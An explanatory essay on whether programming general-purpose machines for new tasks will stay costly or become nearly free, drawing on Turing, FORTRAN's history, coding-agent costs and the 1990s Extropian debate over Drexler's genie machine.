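# Whether programming general-purpose machines for new tasks will stay costly and specialist or become nearly free

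## What programming a general-purpose machine involves and what it costs

A general-purpose machine can do many different tasks, depending on the instructions people give it. The computer is the purest example. Programmable machine tools and industrial robots also qualify, because a new job requires new instructions and only sometimes new equipment. Programming is the work of deciding what the instructions should be and putting them into a form the machine can follow. Trained people have done most of this work since the first electronic computers of the 1940s, and some of them have expected since then that machines would take it over.

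### One machine, many tasks

The idea that a single machine could be enough comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing, whose main papers are collected in *The Essential Turing* (2004). In 1936 he described an imaginary device, which the logician Alonzo Church soon named the Turing machine. It has an endless tape divided into squares and a scanner that looks at one square at a time. The scanner can print or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and switch between a few internal states. A table specifies what the scanner does in each state.

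Each of Turing's machines is defined by its table of instructions, and one of his examples has a table of four lines. In state a, on a blank square, the machine prints 0, moves right and goes into state b. In b it moves right and goes into c. In c it prints 1, moves right and goes into d, and in d it moves right and returns to a. The machine therefore prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever, leaving a blank square after each digit.

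Turing then showed that some machines, called universal machines, have tables elaborate enough to let them read the table of any other Turing machine and do whatever that machine would have done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* explains that, in modern terms, the table is the program and the universal machine is the computer. In a 1948 report, Turing concluded that nobody needs an infinity of machines for an infinity of jobs, because "the office work of 'programming' the universal machine" replaces the engineering problem of building them.

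The cost therefore moves from building machines to programming them, and the theory gives no indication of how large it will be. Universality guarantees that a suitable instruction table exists for any purely mechanical process, but somebody still has to find it. Turing expected a great deal of such work, since "every known process has got to be translated into instruction table form", though he added that the machine itself could do the mechanical parts of the translation.

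On early hardware, even switching from one job to another took a lot of work. ENIAC, an American computer that began running at the end of 1945, had no stored instructions at first. Franz Alt, quoted in *Programming the ENIAC* (da Cruz, 2011), remembered about 40 plugboards, each several feet in size, and thousands of wires to plug for each new problem. Plugging took several days and checking took many more, so the operators changed problems only once every few weeks. From July 1947 engineers converted the machine to run coded instructions, which they set on banks of switches. By April 1948 it was running an 840-instruction simulation of neutrons in nuclear fission (Shustek, 2016, *Programming the ENIAC*). Later computers kept instructions in the same memory as the data, which made it trivial to load a different program, but people still had to work out the correct instructions.

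### From a request to a working program

Turing described that work in a 1947 lecture on the ACE, a computer then being designed in London. One section would first check that a customer's problem was self-consistent and in a suitable form. A second would take standard instruction tables from the shelf and write the few new ones the job needed. Staff would then punch, assemble and check the cards before feeding them in. This outline still largely fits modern requests, such as a shop owner asking for software that reorders stock when it runs low.

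The owner must first state what that means. "Low" has to become a number, probably a different one for each product, and the right number depends on how long the supplier takes to deliver. Does a crate in the back room count as stock? Should the program reorder Christmas cards in January? How much may it spend without asking? A specification is a statement of what a program must and must not do, separate from how it does it. Writing one means answering such questions, including those the owner has never had to put into words because an experienced assistant knew the answers. Turing warned his audience that trouble "is bound to result" with a computer unless one says exactly what one means.

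Next, someone writes the instructions. Few programmers now do this in the machine's own code. They use a programming language, and a program called a compiler translates their instructions into machine code. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) points out that compilers let engineers write clean, readable text and still get fast programs. More recently, coding agents have begun to do much of the writing. These are AI systems that take a request in ordinary language, then write, run and correct programs over many steps. The shop owner could type the request into one today.

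Checking comes after that or alongside it. One could run the program on last year's sales and see what it would have ordered. Other faults take more imagination to find. The till may report minus three tins of soup after a mistyped return, or the connection may drop after an order is sent but before the program records it, so the program orders everything again. For some programs, a machine-checked proof can replace much of this testing, but *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* acknowledges that people must still make sure the specification captures what they intended.

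The program also has to work in this particular shop. The till comes from one company, the supplier takes orders through a password-protected web page, and the two use different product codes. Fitting a machine and its program to a particular site, its equipment and its other systems is usually called integration. The program then needs upkeep, because a change such as the supplier redesigning the web page or the shop opening a second branch can make a correct program wrong within months, even if nobody has edited it.

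A real system shows all of these parts at a similar scale. Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti (2026), in *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce*, report on an exam-grading application that one of them built with a coding agent, writing no code by hand. The first version took three working days and graded a real exam of 27 students. The trouble came elsewhere:

- A report for students met its specification and was still wrong, because the specification asked for checkboxes and the students needed readable feedback.
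- Four features passed every automated test and failed in use. The tests had used stand-ins for the web browser and the language model, and the faults lay in how the program dealt with the real ones.
- The move from a laptop to a server brought four more problems, among them a password that the server software garbled and a missing library.
- When the developer later added a second way of grading, about fifteen screens showed wrong or empty results, because each had its own copy of the scoring rules.

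This is one developer's experience, and her situation was unusually favourable. She was also the user and the expert on grading, so she could judge each result immediately.

The machine's own computation also costs money. This hardly matters for the finished stock program, but a coding agent is billed by the token, the unit of text that an AI model reads or writes. The AI company Anthropic says its agent, Claude Code, cost an average of about $13 per developer per active day in 2026, or $150 to $250 a month. A year earlier, Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* gave a figure of $6 a day. Both are averages over whatever work people were doing, so the rise does not mean that a given task became more expensive. The bill also depends on how well the user states the request. According to Anthropic, a vague instruction to improve a body of code makes the agent search broadly through it, while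 a specific one requires it to read only a few files.

### Adding up the parts

The total cost of a new task is a sum:

total = stating + writing + checking + fitting + upkeep + computation

Suppose the stock program takes 100 hours before it first runs in the shop, not counting upkeep and computation. The hours below are made up for illustration.

| Part | Hours at first | Writing 100 times cheaper | Writing and checking both 100 times cheaper |
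|---|---|---|---|
| Stating | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Writing | 35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Checking | 30 | 30 | 0.3 |
| Fitting | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 65.35 | 35.65 |

A hundredfold cut in the largest part takes away about a third of the total. If one part makes up a share p of the total and shrinks by a factor of k, the new total is 1 − p + p/k of the old one, which never falls below 1 − p. Computer designers know this as Amdahl's law, and Weber and colleagues apply it to programming itself. Programming can therefore become nearly free only if every part of the work shrinks. For the whole job to take one hour, each part has to take less than an hour, including the owner's work of deciding what she wants, which now takes 20 hours.

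Surveys disagree about how much of developers' time goes to writing code, partly because they count different things. *Time Warp* (2025), a survey of Microsoft developers, found that coding took about 11 per cent of the working week, slightly less than meetings, and debugging another 9 per cent. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) surveyed 21 developers and found that writing code took 29 per cent, debugging 14 per cent and running tests 10 per cent. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a survey that puts coding above 60 per cent, but that figure includes debugging and refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does). For whole projects, Bain & Company's *Technology Report* estimates that writing and testing code together take 25 to 35 per cent of the time from idea to launch. These figures are mostly people's own estimates, and a working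 week is only a rough guide to the cost of a project. Still, going by the two surveys that measure writing code separately, developers would save about 11 to 29 per cent of their week if writing code took no time.

The sum treats the parts as independent, but they can affect each other. Making code cheaper to write can lower the cost of stating what the program should do. Weber and colleagues found it quicker to look at a version of the student report built by the agent and ask for another, at a few minutes a round, than to specify the report properly in advance. Cheaper code can also raise other costs, since more code means more to review and maintain.

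*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who took up AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Agents that work alongside the developer increased the number of lines written by 741 per cent, but increased releases, the packaged versions that go out to users, by only 20 per cent. With all the AI tools combined, including agents that work unattended, releases rose by 30 per cent.

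Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which software passes through stages, each combining the previous stage's output with human effort. Their estimates fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. This elasticity measures how readily one input can replace another, and a value below 1 means that plenty of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. If 1 per cent more incoming material raises a stage's output by θ per cent, then increasing that material without limit, while human effort stays fixed, raises output by at most a factor of (1 − θ)^(−1/3). When θ is one half, the gain is at most 26 per cent.

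Holding effort fixed makes the ceiling look lower than it is, because real developers would move some of their spare hours to the bottleneck. The study also counts releases without measuring their quality, and its data end in early 2026, several generations of models ago. I expect the numbers to change, but the arithmetic behind them applies as long as any stage depends on scarce human effort.

### Originals and copies

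Most of the costs so far are design costs, the one-off costs of working out a new program or product, which stay the same however many copies people make. Marginal cost is the cost of making or running one more copy. The economist Paul Romer treats a design or list of instructions as a good with a high cost for the first unit and none for later ones, and software comes very close to this. Copying a program has been almost free for decades, and people can often get an existing program within minutes for little or nothing, so the dispute is about programs that do not exist yet.

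Design cost explains why so many shops run the same software. To use invented figures again, if a stock program costs £50,000 to design and 10,000 shops use it, each shop's share is £5. An owner with unusual needs would have to pay the whole £50,000, and usually adapts those needs to fit existing software instead. A fall in design cost therefore matters most for programs that only a few people want. Turing's shelf of standard tables saved work in the same way, because the method for a common calculation had to be worked out only once and could then be reused.

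Some costs don't fit neatly under either heading. Integration has to be repeated at every new site, so a program that is free to copy may still be expensive to install. Some programs also cost money each time they run. The grading application sends students' answers to a commercial language model, so every exam adds to the bill. Running costs are even clearer with a machine tool, which uses as much metal for the second part as for the first.

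### Nearly free, nearly instantaneous, no expert

The forecast that machines will program themselves combines three claims: new programs will cost almost nothing, they will be ready almost immediately, and the person asking for them will need no training. Any of these could come true without the others.

The grading application was quick to build and needed little paid labour, but it did need an expert. Its developer used her background in software engineering to recognise a browser restriction, diagnose a cut-off reply from the language model and decide where student data could lawfully be stored. Weber and colleagues write that "zero code is not zero technical skill", and suspect that a teacher without that background would have got stuck or put something insecure into use.

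A cheap program can still take a long time to check. An agent may write the stock program in an hour, but the owner will not know whether its Christmas rule works until December, unless last year's records are enough to test it. Several agents working at once may finish sooner than one, but they can also cost more. Anthropic reports that such teams use about seven times as many tokens as an ordinary session when each agent plans before acting.

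An owner with no training might manage the whole job alone over twenty evenings, with no expert and for almost no money. Whether her program is nearly free then depends on the value of her time.

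## The dispute over machines that produce whatever they are asked for

Since the late 1940s, people have argued over whether those twenty evenings could shrink to one sentence typed into a machine. The argument began with computers and spread from 1986 to an imaginary factory that would make objects as readily as a computer runs programs. In the 1990s, a few enthusiasts and sceptics debated the idea on an internet mailing list. Nobody has built the factory, but to argue about it they had to ask what would stay expensive once making things cost almost nothing, a question that had already come up with software.

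### Forecasts that programmers would disappear

In *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, his talk on the ACE, Turing (1947) called the people who planned instruction tables masters and those who fed in the cards servants. He thought the machine would eventually take over from both. The masters were at risk because "as soon as any technique becomes at all stereotyped" somebody can devise instruction tables that let the computer carry it out alone (reprinted in Tech Monitor's *20th of February, 1947*). Turing suspected that the masters would resist giving up their jobs and would surround their work with mystery.

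The forecast depends on what "stereotyped" means. A technique becomes stereotyped after someone has worked it out and repeated it often enough to describe it exactly. If machines take over only such techniques, each piece of programming eventually becomes cheap, while programmers move on to work that nobody has yet reduced to rules. Programming as a whole becomes cheap only if machines can also learn how to work out new tasks.

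Herbert Simon, an American economist and a founder of AI research, made a bolder forecast. He thought it far more likely that "the programming occupation will become extinct" than that it would become all-powerful, and added that computers would increasingly program themselves. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, quoted these words in 2025 as terrible career advice, without naming a book. They appear to come from "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", a 1960 essay that Simon reprinted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965).

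Simon's editors had asked him who or what would run the company of 1985, and many managers in those years feared that the answer was the programmers, which explains the odd contrast with "all-powerful". *Letting the "Computer Boys" Take Over* (Ensmenger, 2003) describes how executives resented the young specialists whose systems they could not understand. Executives like these would have found the predicted extinction of programmers reassuring.

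Simon's 1965 book also contains his better-known prediction, quoted in *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* (Gorelik, 2026), that machines would be capable within twenty years of "any work that a man can do". Yet his 1960 essay lists abilities in which people would keep an advantage. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) reports that Simon put the flexible use of the brain as a general problem-solver first, followed by flexible senses and hands, and legs that can cross rough ground. Langlois thinks these predictions have held up remarkably well.

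The two positions are compatible because comparative advantage is relative. People may do the open-ended work even where machines do it better, if machines are further ahead at everything else. But the theory predicts who will do a job, not how much the job will cost.

Willis Ware, a long-time analyst of the computer industry, gave the opposite forecast in a 1965 editorial that Ensmenger quotes. Ware wrote that better programming languages "will not shorten the intellectual activity" of analysing a problem, and he estimated that analysis and definition took at least half of a project's hours. If he was right, making coding free would have cut the cost of a project by at most half. Ensmenger's history supports him for that period. Managers found that the new languages removed clerical errors but did little about the underlying complexity. Two years after the editorial, observers counted at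 least 100,000 American programmers and an immediate need for 50,000 more.

Other people had the same hope for other tools. In his 1972 lecture *The Humble Programmer*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra recalled the "naive expectation" that programming would stop being a problem once computers became more powerful. COBOL, a business language that reads somewhat like English, raised hopes that managers would write their own programs. Gorelik observes that managers still do not write COBOL, though many people who would never have called themselves programmers ended up writing something. In *Application Development Without Programmers*, published in the early 1980s, James Martin warned that programmers "will instinctively resist" (Willison, 2025, *14th July 2025*).

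This record counts heavily against the forecasters' dates, but it is weaker evidence about what machines can ever do, because each forecast concerned a different tool. COBOL's failure to turn managers into programmers, for example, is little evidence about language models. Good (1962), a British mathematician who had worked with Turing, set a condition instead of a date. He thought people would be able to program in ordinary typed language if and only if nearly perfect machine translation became possible, because both require a deep analysis of meaning. Large language models have since combined the two abilities.

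### Drexler's genie machine

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler extended the hope from programs to physical objects. He described assemblers, hypothetical molecule-sized machines that would build things by putting molecules in chosen positions. Assemblers could also build more assemblers, so a few could multiply into a great many at little cost. Like a computer, a mass of them could do a huge range of jobs but would need instructions to do anything useful.

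Drexler expected AI to supply the instructions. He wrote that some AI systems would eventually combine great technical ability with the social ability to understand human speech and wishes. Given energy, materials and assemblers, such a system would deserve the name "genie machine": "What you ask for, it will produce." The idea quickly reached a wide public. *Editor's Notes* (1987), in Compute!, an American magazine for home-computer owners, gave Drexler's expected date as twenty years away, "give or take a decade or two", or between 1987 and 2027.

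A genie machine would need to cut several costs at once. Its social ability would reduce the work of stating what the customer wants, its technical ability would take over design, and its assemblers would make the product. The assemblers attracted most of the attention, but on their own they would only make things cheaply that had already been designed.

### The knowledge inside the machine

Ten years later, subscribers to the Extropians mailing list were debating what assemblers would do to the economy. The Extropians expected technology to transform human life, and most assumed that something like an assembler was possible. Damien Broderick, an Australian writer, noticed how often their descriptions mentioned programming or instruction in passing. One member had proposed a device called a "seed". Broderick thought it was a nice idea, but said the seed was "chockful of knowledge" that people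 would have to put there through enormous effort.

In *Re: Nanotechnology*, Robin Hanson (1996), who later became an economics professor, took Broderick's main point to be that advanced nanotechnology needs very complex software that contains or has access to knowledge of how to design and assemble things. John Clark, another subscriber, had replied in effect that it would still happen some day. Hanson concluded that the two men might not disagree much.

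Clark and Broderick did not disagree about whether such machines are possible. Cost is a separate question, because Clark can be right that somebody will eventually write the software while Broderick is right about the effort. How much that effort matters depends on how much knowledge carries over from one product to the next. If the knowledge in a seed for a chair also serves for tables and shelves, people pay for most of it once, but if every new product needs mostly new knowledge, they keep paying.

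Two weeks earlier Hanson had argued about cost with another subscriber, Dan Clemmensen. Clemmensen (1996), in *Re: The Singularity and Nanotechnology*, predicted that assemblers would retool themselves for each job, so that a single custom-made item would cost hardly more than a mass-produced one. An individual would need only a design, matter and energy, and could drop out of the economy altogether. He also expected fast progress, since each generation of nanotechnology would help build a better one.

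Hanson (1996) replied under the same title that physical production, including the labour to run it, took only about 15 per cent of American GDP, a figure he gave from memory. Companies also have to invent products, retool for them and sell them. Feedback between generations of machines guarantees that change will happen but not how fast, he argued, and imagining, designing, testing and tuning a product all take "time and intelligence". Early nanotechnology would not provide the comfortable life that Clemmensen described, because that would need very advanced designs and intelligent machines.

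Hanson's list still describes the work, but he did not claim that the intelligence must be human. If a machine supplies it, the work may take less time and cost less in wages. His point does mean that anyone who argues that cheap assemblers will lead to cheap new products must also explain who or what will design them.

### Program the robots or pay them

In 1999 Lyle Burkhead, who ran a website called Geniebusters, tried to show that no explanation could succeed. *Re: Geniebusters* (Burkhead, 1999) sets out the site's central argument with a story about an oil pipeline.

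Burkhead imagines a man who wants a tunnel and a pipeline from his back yard to the Saudi oil fields. He could never build it alone, but in this story Exxon obeys him. He hands its chief executive a specification, the executives assign the work, subcontractors drop their other jobs, and five years later the oil is flowing. The obvious weak point is Exxon's obedience. Burkhead then shrinks every employee to the size of a mite, keeping all their skills, tools and computers. He asks why this Exxon would take orders that the real one would refuse, and whether shrinking it further, to the size of molecules, would make any difference.

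Burkhead then sets scale aside. The economy already produces whatever people ask for, at a price, so the dizzying part of Drexler's prospect is that AI will do the designing and "design will be free". Burkhead uses the word "Genie" for a worker that has at least human intelligence, with senses and hands to match, and works for nothing. His case against the Genie follows.

1. Either people have to program the robots that build a skyscraper, or they do not.
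2. If they do, the programming is labour, and the skyscraper is not free.
3. If they do not, the robots make the decisions for themselves, which makes them agents rather than automatons.
4. Agents with at least human intelligence will not work unless somebody pays them or finds another way to motivate them.
5. Skyscrapers will therefore never be free.

Burkhead called this a logical point rather than a technical one. He did not deny that AI or molecular machines might exist, but argued that a team of robots able to build a skyscraper unaided would be a contractor, and customers would have to deal with it as one.

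Burkhead's critics on the list agreed with him more than the tone suggests. Brown (1999), in *Geniebusters*, agreed completely that inventing nanotechnology would not by itself lead to genie machines or the end of economics. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999), who was then writing about how to build an AI more intelligent than people, accused Burkhead in *Re: Geniebusters* of attacking a straw man. He said Burkhead was criticizing a popular simplification that Drexler's later technical book, *Nanosystems*, had left behind. The complaint is fair about nanotechnology in general, but Burkhead quoted the genie passage accurately, and a popular version of a forecast is open to criticism too.

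### Whether capable software needs a salary

Most of the replies attacked the fourth step. Billy Brown pointed out that programs with no inner life had already done things people once thought required a mind, and he expected more of this, especially in automated manufacturing. Yudkowsky said that human selfishness is independent of intelligence and even hinders it. Lorrey (1999), in *Re: Geniebusters*, argued that people ask for pay because of how their motives evolved, and that an AI has no children to house.

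These replies refute the claim that intelligence logically requires wanting a wage. Intelligence is an ability to work out how to do things, while wanting a wage is a motive. Burkhead observed that the two go together in people but gave no reason why they must. Coding agents have since made the difference easier to see, because they choose their own methods over hours of work without being paid a salary. Burkhead could answer that they still fall short of human intelligence, but then his third step fails, because they make decisions that nobody programmed without being the human-level agents he had in mind.

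Yudkowsky conceded, however, that people cannot give AIs orders "after a certain point", though for technical rather than logical reasons. If he was right, the most capable systems would not be genie machines either, and shaping the motives of the others would be design work with its own costs.

Michael Lorrey also considered what would happen if an AI did ask for pay. Its cost of living consists of electricity and its share of the price of the hardware. Because people could copy such workers easily, the supply would be large, and competition would push the price of their work down towards that cost. With invented figures, suppose that designing a building takes a human architect 1,000 hours at £50 an hour, or £50,000. If a software architect works ten times as fast on hardware and power costing £2 an hour, the same design costs:

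(1,000 ÷ 10) × £2 = £200

That is not free, but few customers would complain about the difference.

The result holds only if many suppliers can run copies, a condition the participants treated lightly. If one company controls the only good software architect, it can charge almost £50,000 and keep the difference. Darin Sunley, another of Burkhead's critics, argued that software workers are "neither rare nor particularly expensive" because anyone can duplicate them, and he dismissed licensing agreements as irrelevant. Lorrey saw the problem more clearly. He pointed to the seed company Monsanto, which he said had engineered a gene to stop its plants from reproducing outside its control, and he expected designs for nanotechnology to carry similar protection. Hardware and power could also stay expensive if demand for software workers grew faster than their supply. Burkhead was therefore partly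 right that somebody has to be paid, but the money goes to the owners of the model and the machines, as it already does with agents that bill by the token.

The second step is weak for a different reason, which is that a builder can reuse a program without repeating the labour of writing it. In the message that Lorrey quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that you can build ten million skyscrapers "as easy - or as hard - as one". He added that Burkhead's reasoning would also prove that he himself could not have the web browser Netscape Navigator on his desk, since it took a whole company to produce. He could have it because millions of users shared its design cost. But a person who wanted a browser that did not yet exist would still have needed something like that company.

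Sunley's example of cheap complexity has the same limit. He had paid about $900 for a 450-megahertz Pentium II, while his father had paid about $2,000 in the late 1980s for a much simpler 20-megahertz machine. The price of a complex object can therefore fall a long way, but processor makers sell each design in enormous numbers, so these prices are little guide to the cost of designing a processor.

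Sunley's argument about reuse was stronger. Whoever designed his computer had chosen and combined existing components instead of designing new ones for it, and Sunley expected nanotechnology to spread this practice to other products. Like Turing's standard tables, reusable parts reduce how much of a design has to be new, but the designer still has to deal with whatever they do not cover.

### A compiler for matter

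Brown also proposed a way to make the programming cheaper, which Burkhead (1999) quotes in *RE: Geniebusters*. An engineer would write a high-level design calling for a certain part, and software much like a compiler would turn the design into low-level instructions for filling a volume of space with a regular pattern of atoms. An ordinary object made this way need not cost much more to design than it does now, although Brown expected the fabricator to need human supervision.

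Burkhead answered that the difficulty of a design depends on the complexity of the task, not the size of the parts, so a design problem for assemblers is "neither harder nor easier". This does not refute Brown's proposal, and in effect it supports Brown's point that placing atoms need not add much to the cost of design. A matter compiler would do for a bracket what an ordinary compiler does for a payroll program. The engineer would no longer plan each atom, but would still have to decide what the bracket must hold, how much it may bend and where the screws go.

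Lorrey wanted to automate the earlier stages of the work as well. He thought that, given a large enough database of past work, a user would only have to "set goals and other parameters". The machines would find possible solutions, choose the best one, design the product and the process and tooling for making it, gather and refine the materials, and manufacture the result. Modern coding agents follow a similar plan for software, so the proposal holds up well. But it includes no step for testing the finished product, and setting "goals and other parameters" includes everything that the shop owner spent her first 20 hours deciding.

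This part of Burkhead's argument still holds. He wrote that a Genie would save people the trouble of focusing their imagination and putting their vision into articulate language. In his own story, the chief executive of Exxon receives a finished specification. Somebody has already chosen the pipe's route and diameter and decided what to do about the countries in between. Exxon obeys only after that work is done, however completely and cheaply it does so. An intelligent contractor can propose a route and ask sensible questions, which may greatly reduce the effort, but a customer who cares about the answers still has to consider them.

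### What remains when making things is cheap

Hanson returned to the subject in 2003, when organisers invited him to a workshop on the social effects of nanotechnology. He tried out his ideas on the Extropians' list in *Social Implications of Nanotech* (Hanson 2003). He imagined general manufacturing devices near people's homes that would work from downloaded designs and a few raw materials, and asked what would have to be true for them to change the economy.

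He observed that manufacturing made up about 15 per cent of the cost of most consumer goods, and that physical capital was about a third of that, the rest being labour and design. On those figures, free factory equipment would lower the price of a typical product by about 5 per cent, and wholly free manufacturing by about 15. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to goods instead of programs. The figures are rough, and very cheap manufacturing might also lower other costs, such as transport, by moving production closer to the customer.

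A home factory is unattractive if a technician has to visit whenever it jams, so production has to be almost completely automatic. Someone must then foresee the jams and design a process that detects and repairs them. Hanson concluded that design costs "may be a lot higher". Such automation replaces some of the repeated labour of production with a larger one-off design cost.

Hanson's published paper, *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, followed in 2006. He called it a very preliminary analysis and ordered the scenarios from conservative to radical, each adding assumptions to the one before. He thought the conservative ones were more likely.

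| Scenario | Added assumption | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic precision | Manufacturers can put some atoms where they want | New products appear, such as smaller sensors and perhaps tiny medical implants |
| General plants | General-purpose plants displace most specialised ones | Designing and retooling for a new product costs less, so products vary more |
| Local production | Small general plants in or near homes dominate manufacturing | Transport and production labour mostly disappear as costs, and hobbyists can design products |
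| Over-capacity | Local plants are so fast and cheap that they usually stand idle | Design, marketing and regulation make up most of the total cost |
| Self-reproduction | A plant can copy itself in much less than a year | The first group to succeed may gain a large and sudden advantage |

General-purpose factories will not necessarily replace specialised ones. Hanson compared them with computers, which displaced most special-purpose signal processors even though the special devices were faster and used fewer transistors and less energy. This happened because mass production made computers cheap, and because programming one was usually easier than designing and building a new device. A general factory would have to offer similar savings, large enough to outweigh the time, energy and materials it wastes. In 2003 most manufacturing equipment was still highly specialised.

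Over-capacity matters because it changes how much of a machine's cost each product has to cover. When a plant is busy, making a chair means not making something else, so its price has to cover a share of the plant's cost. When the plant would otherwise stand idle, as most home computers do, one more chair costs little beyond materials, energy and waste disposal. Hanson noted that existing factories also have low marginal costs when they run below capacity, but their owners generally run them close to full.

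At that stage most consumer goods would resemble software and music, with high fixed costs and cheap copies. Design would make up a larger share of the price, even if designers charged no more than before. Suppose a chair costs £20,000 to design and £80 to make, and 1,000 people buy it. Each buyer pays £20 for the design, a fifth of the £100 total. If the cost of making the chair falls to £5, the total falls to £25 and design makes up four-fifths of it. A customer who wants a chair that nobody else wants also saves £75, but her bill falls only from £20,080 to £20,005.

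A genie machine is meant to serve exactly this customer, and general plants and idle capacity would help her little unless they also made design easier. Hanson thought general plants would make it somewhat easier, because they lower the cost of planning production. Self-reproduction would mainly bring cheap plants sooner. Even the size of the first group's advantage would depend partly on whether there were designs that could exploit it.

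Speed follows the same pattern. Hanson's later essay on Overcoming Bias, *My Critique Of Drexler*, quotes Drexler's expectation that a revolution in manufacturing "could unfold at the speed of new digital media". Hanson compares such a sudden change to a helicopter picking up hikers and carrying them to a distant valley. Digital media spread quickly because a finished file takes seconds to send. But when Drexler made the comparison, writing a novel or a good program took much longer, and a factory that worked from files would likewise have had to wait for its designs.

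### Why free sharing leaves new designs to pay for

Clemmensen had already suggested a way around the cost of design in 1996, when he wrote that people might invent and market many items informally, "the way cooks trade recipes". Nobody pays a royalty to bake bread, and if people shared designs for chairs and pumps the same way, anyone with an assembler could make them for the price of materials and energy.

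Hanson (1996), in *One NanoDream, Deconstructed*, critically examined this idea, which he attributed to Clemmensen, Clark and a third subscriber, Rich Artym. He wrote that it requires a machine that can break down ordinary matter into raw material, scan any object up to the size of a house, plan how to build it, retool itself, build it, and repair or replace itself. Within a hundred generations of copying, nearly everyone with an acre of land could own one.

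Hanson had little doubt that people would eventually be able to build such a device, but he questioned whether the long list of other conditions would all hold. For example, public designs must not be much worse than private ones, and general devices must be nearly as efficient as specialised ones. Owners of designs might enforce copyright by making their products destroy themselves when scanned. Population growth might leave far less than an acre for each person, or most people might prefer to live in cities.

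The machine he describes also has a limitation that he did not dwell on. It can scan an object and plan how to build a copy, but it cannot design a new one. Its owner could have a copy of a neighbour's pump by the evening, but if her own well needed a pump unlike any that existed, she would have to find a designer or learn to design it herself.

Sharing makes an existing design free, but someone still had to spend time working it out. People often do such work willingly, as cooks do, and as programmers do when they write software and give it away. A community of these people can produce many new designs, and someone whose needs resemble those of its members may never have to pay for one. But volunteers choose their own projects, and may have no interest in writing a program to track stock for one particular shop.

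Easy copying also makes it harder for private designers to recover their costs. Hanson suggested they might sell access to large bundles, as cable television companies do. Households would spend most of their income on a package of designs for clothes, furniture, food and cars, and pay separately for materials and energy. The package would be worth buying only if the private designs were better than the free ones. In his 1996 reply to Clemmensen, Hanson thought private designs might be far better, and that good public designs would become widespread only after a delay.

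## Turning a description into working instructions

A genie machine would have to turn requests into instructions. Programmers were trying to automate this long before Drexler named the machine. Their first great success was FORTRAN, a language and compiler that IBM released in April 1957 for its 704 computer. It took over much of the routine work of writing scientific programs, and some users recorded how much they saved.

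### What FORTRAN saved

Backus (1981), in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, recalled the economics that led him to propose the project to his manager at IBM in late 1953. The programmers at a computer centre usually cost at least as much as the computer, and debugging took up between a quarter and a half of the machine's time. If people and machine each account for half of the total, and half of the machine's time goes on debugging, then programming and debugging together make up

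1/2 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4

of the cost of running the centre. Backus expected this share to grow as computers became cheaper.

Tools that made programming easier already existed, but they slowed the computer down by a factor of five or ten. Many programmers had concluded that only a person could write efficient code. Backus's group therefore worried more about the speed of the finished programs than about the design of the language. They thought customers might reject FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as handwritten ones.

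In a preliminary report, IBM (1954) broke down each dollar that customers spent on an average problem. Slightly less than 25 cents went on analysing the problem and planning the program, and slightly more than 25 cents on paying people to code and debug it. Machine time for debugging took about 25 cents, and running the finished program took the rest. Because FORTRAN "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging", IBM expected it to cut the cost of solving a problem by more than half.

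The users' figures came close to this. In *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, Backus, Beeber and colleagues describe a programmer who took a one-day course and then wrote a job in four hours, using 47 statements. The compiler turned them into about 1,000 machine instructions in six minutes. The programmer estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging. This is a single case, chosen by the compiler's own developers, as they acknowledged.

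Better evidence came from the Service Bureau Corporation, which wrote programs under contract and kept careful records. Backus reported in *Automatic Programming* that the company's average cost per debugged instruction was about a quarter as high with FORTRAN as with the older symbolic code. But the company was comparing different jobs, so some of the difference may have come from the kind of work people chose to do in FORTRAN.

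Ryckman reports in *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks* that programming and coding effort at General Motors fell by a factor of between 5 and 10, not counting the time spent formulating and analysing the problem. The overall cost of a typical programming job, including computer time, fell by a factor of only 2½. If the other costs stayed the same, programming and coding must have made up between two-thirds and three-quarters of the original total.

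IBM's promise to halve the cost therefore roughly held, even though programmers still had to debug. Backus later called the group "hopelessly optimistic" about debugging. The first version of the compiler explained errors poorly, and at General Motors a missing parenthesis produced an error message about a "nonzero level reduction". For more than two years, the group also kept expecting to finish the compiler within about six months.

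The compiler took 18 person-years in total, but IBM had to do that design work only once. By the autumn of 1958 about 60 computer centres had the compiler, and it was producing more than half of their machine instructions. Ryckman added that the savings soon became hard to measure, because General Motors began to write larger and more complex programs.

### What the compiler decided

To show what a FORTRAN statement could do, Backus and colleagues used the formula for one root of a quadratic equation. The programmer wrote a single line:

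`ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C))/A`

Two asterisks mean "to the power of", and SQRTF is the square root. The table shows a simplified version of the steps the compiler had to produce, with results for the equation 3x² + 1.7x − 31.92 = 0.

| Step | What the machine does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Divide B by 2 and keep the answer | 0.85 |
| 2 | Multiply that answer by itself | 0.7225 |
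| 3 | Multiply A by C | −95.76 |
| 4 | Subtract the result of step 3 from that of step 2 | 96.4825 |
| 5 | Run the square-root routine | about 9.823 |
| 6 | Subtract the result of step 1 | about 8.973 |
| 7 | Divide by A and store the answer as ROOT | about 2.991 |

Some of these steps needed several machine instructions. To multiply A by C, for example, the 704 first had to load one of them into a register, a small store inside the processor. On average, one FORTRAN statement became seven instructions.

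The compiler worked out the order of the steps from the ordinary rules of algebra, in effect by adding the parentheses that people leave out. Given A + B*C, it defined a new quantity for B*C, calculated that first and added A. It also looked for ways to save time. In the quadratic formula, it calculated B/2 once, although the expression appears twice, and squared the result by multiplying instead of using a slower routine for general powers.

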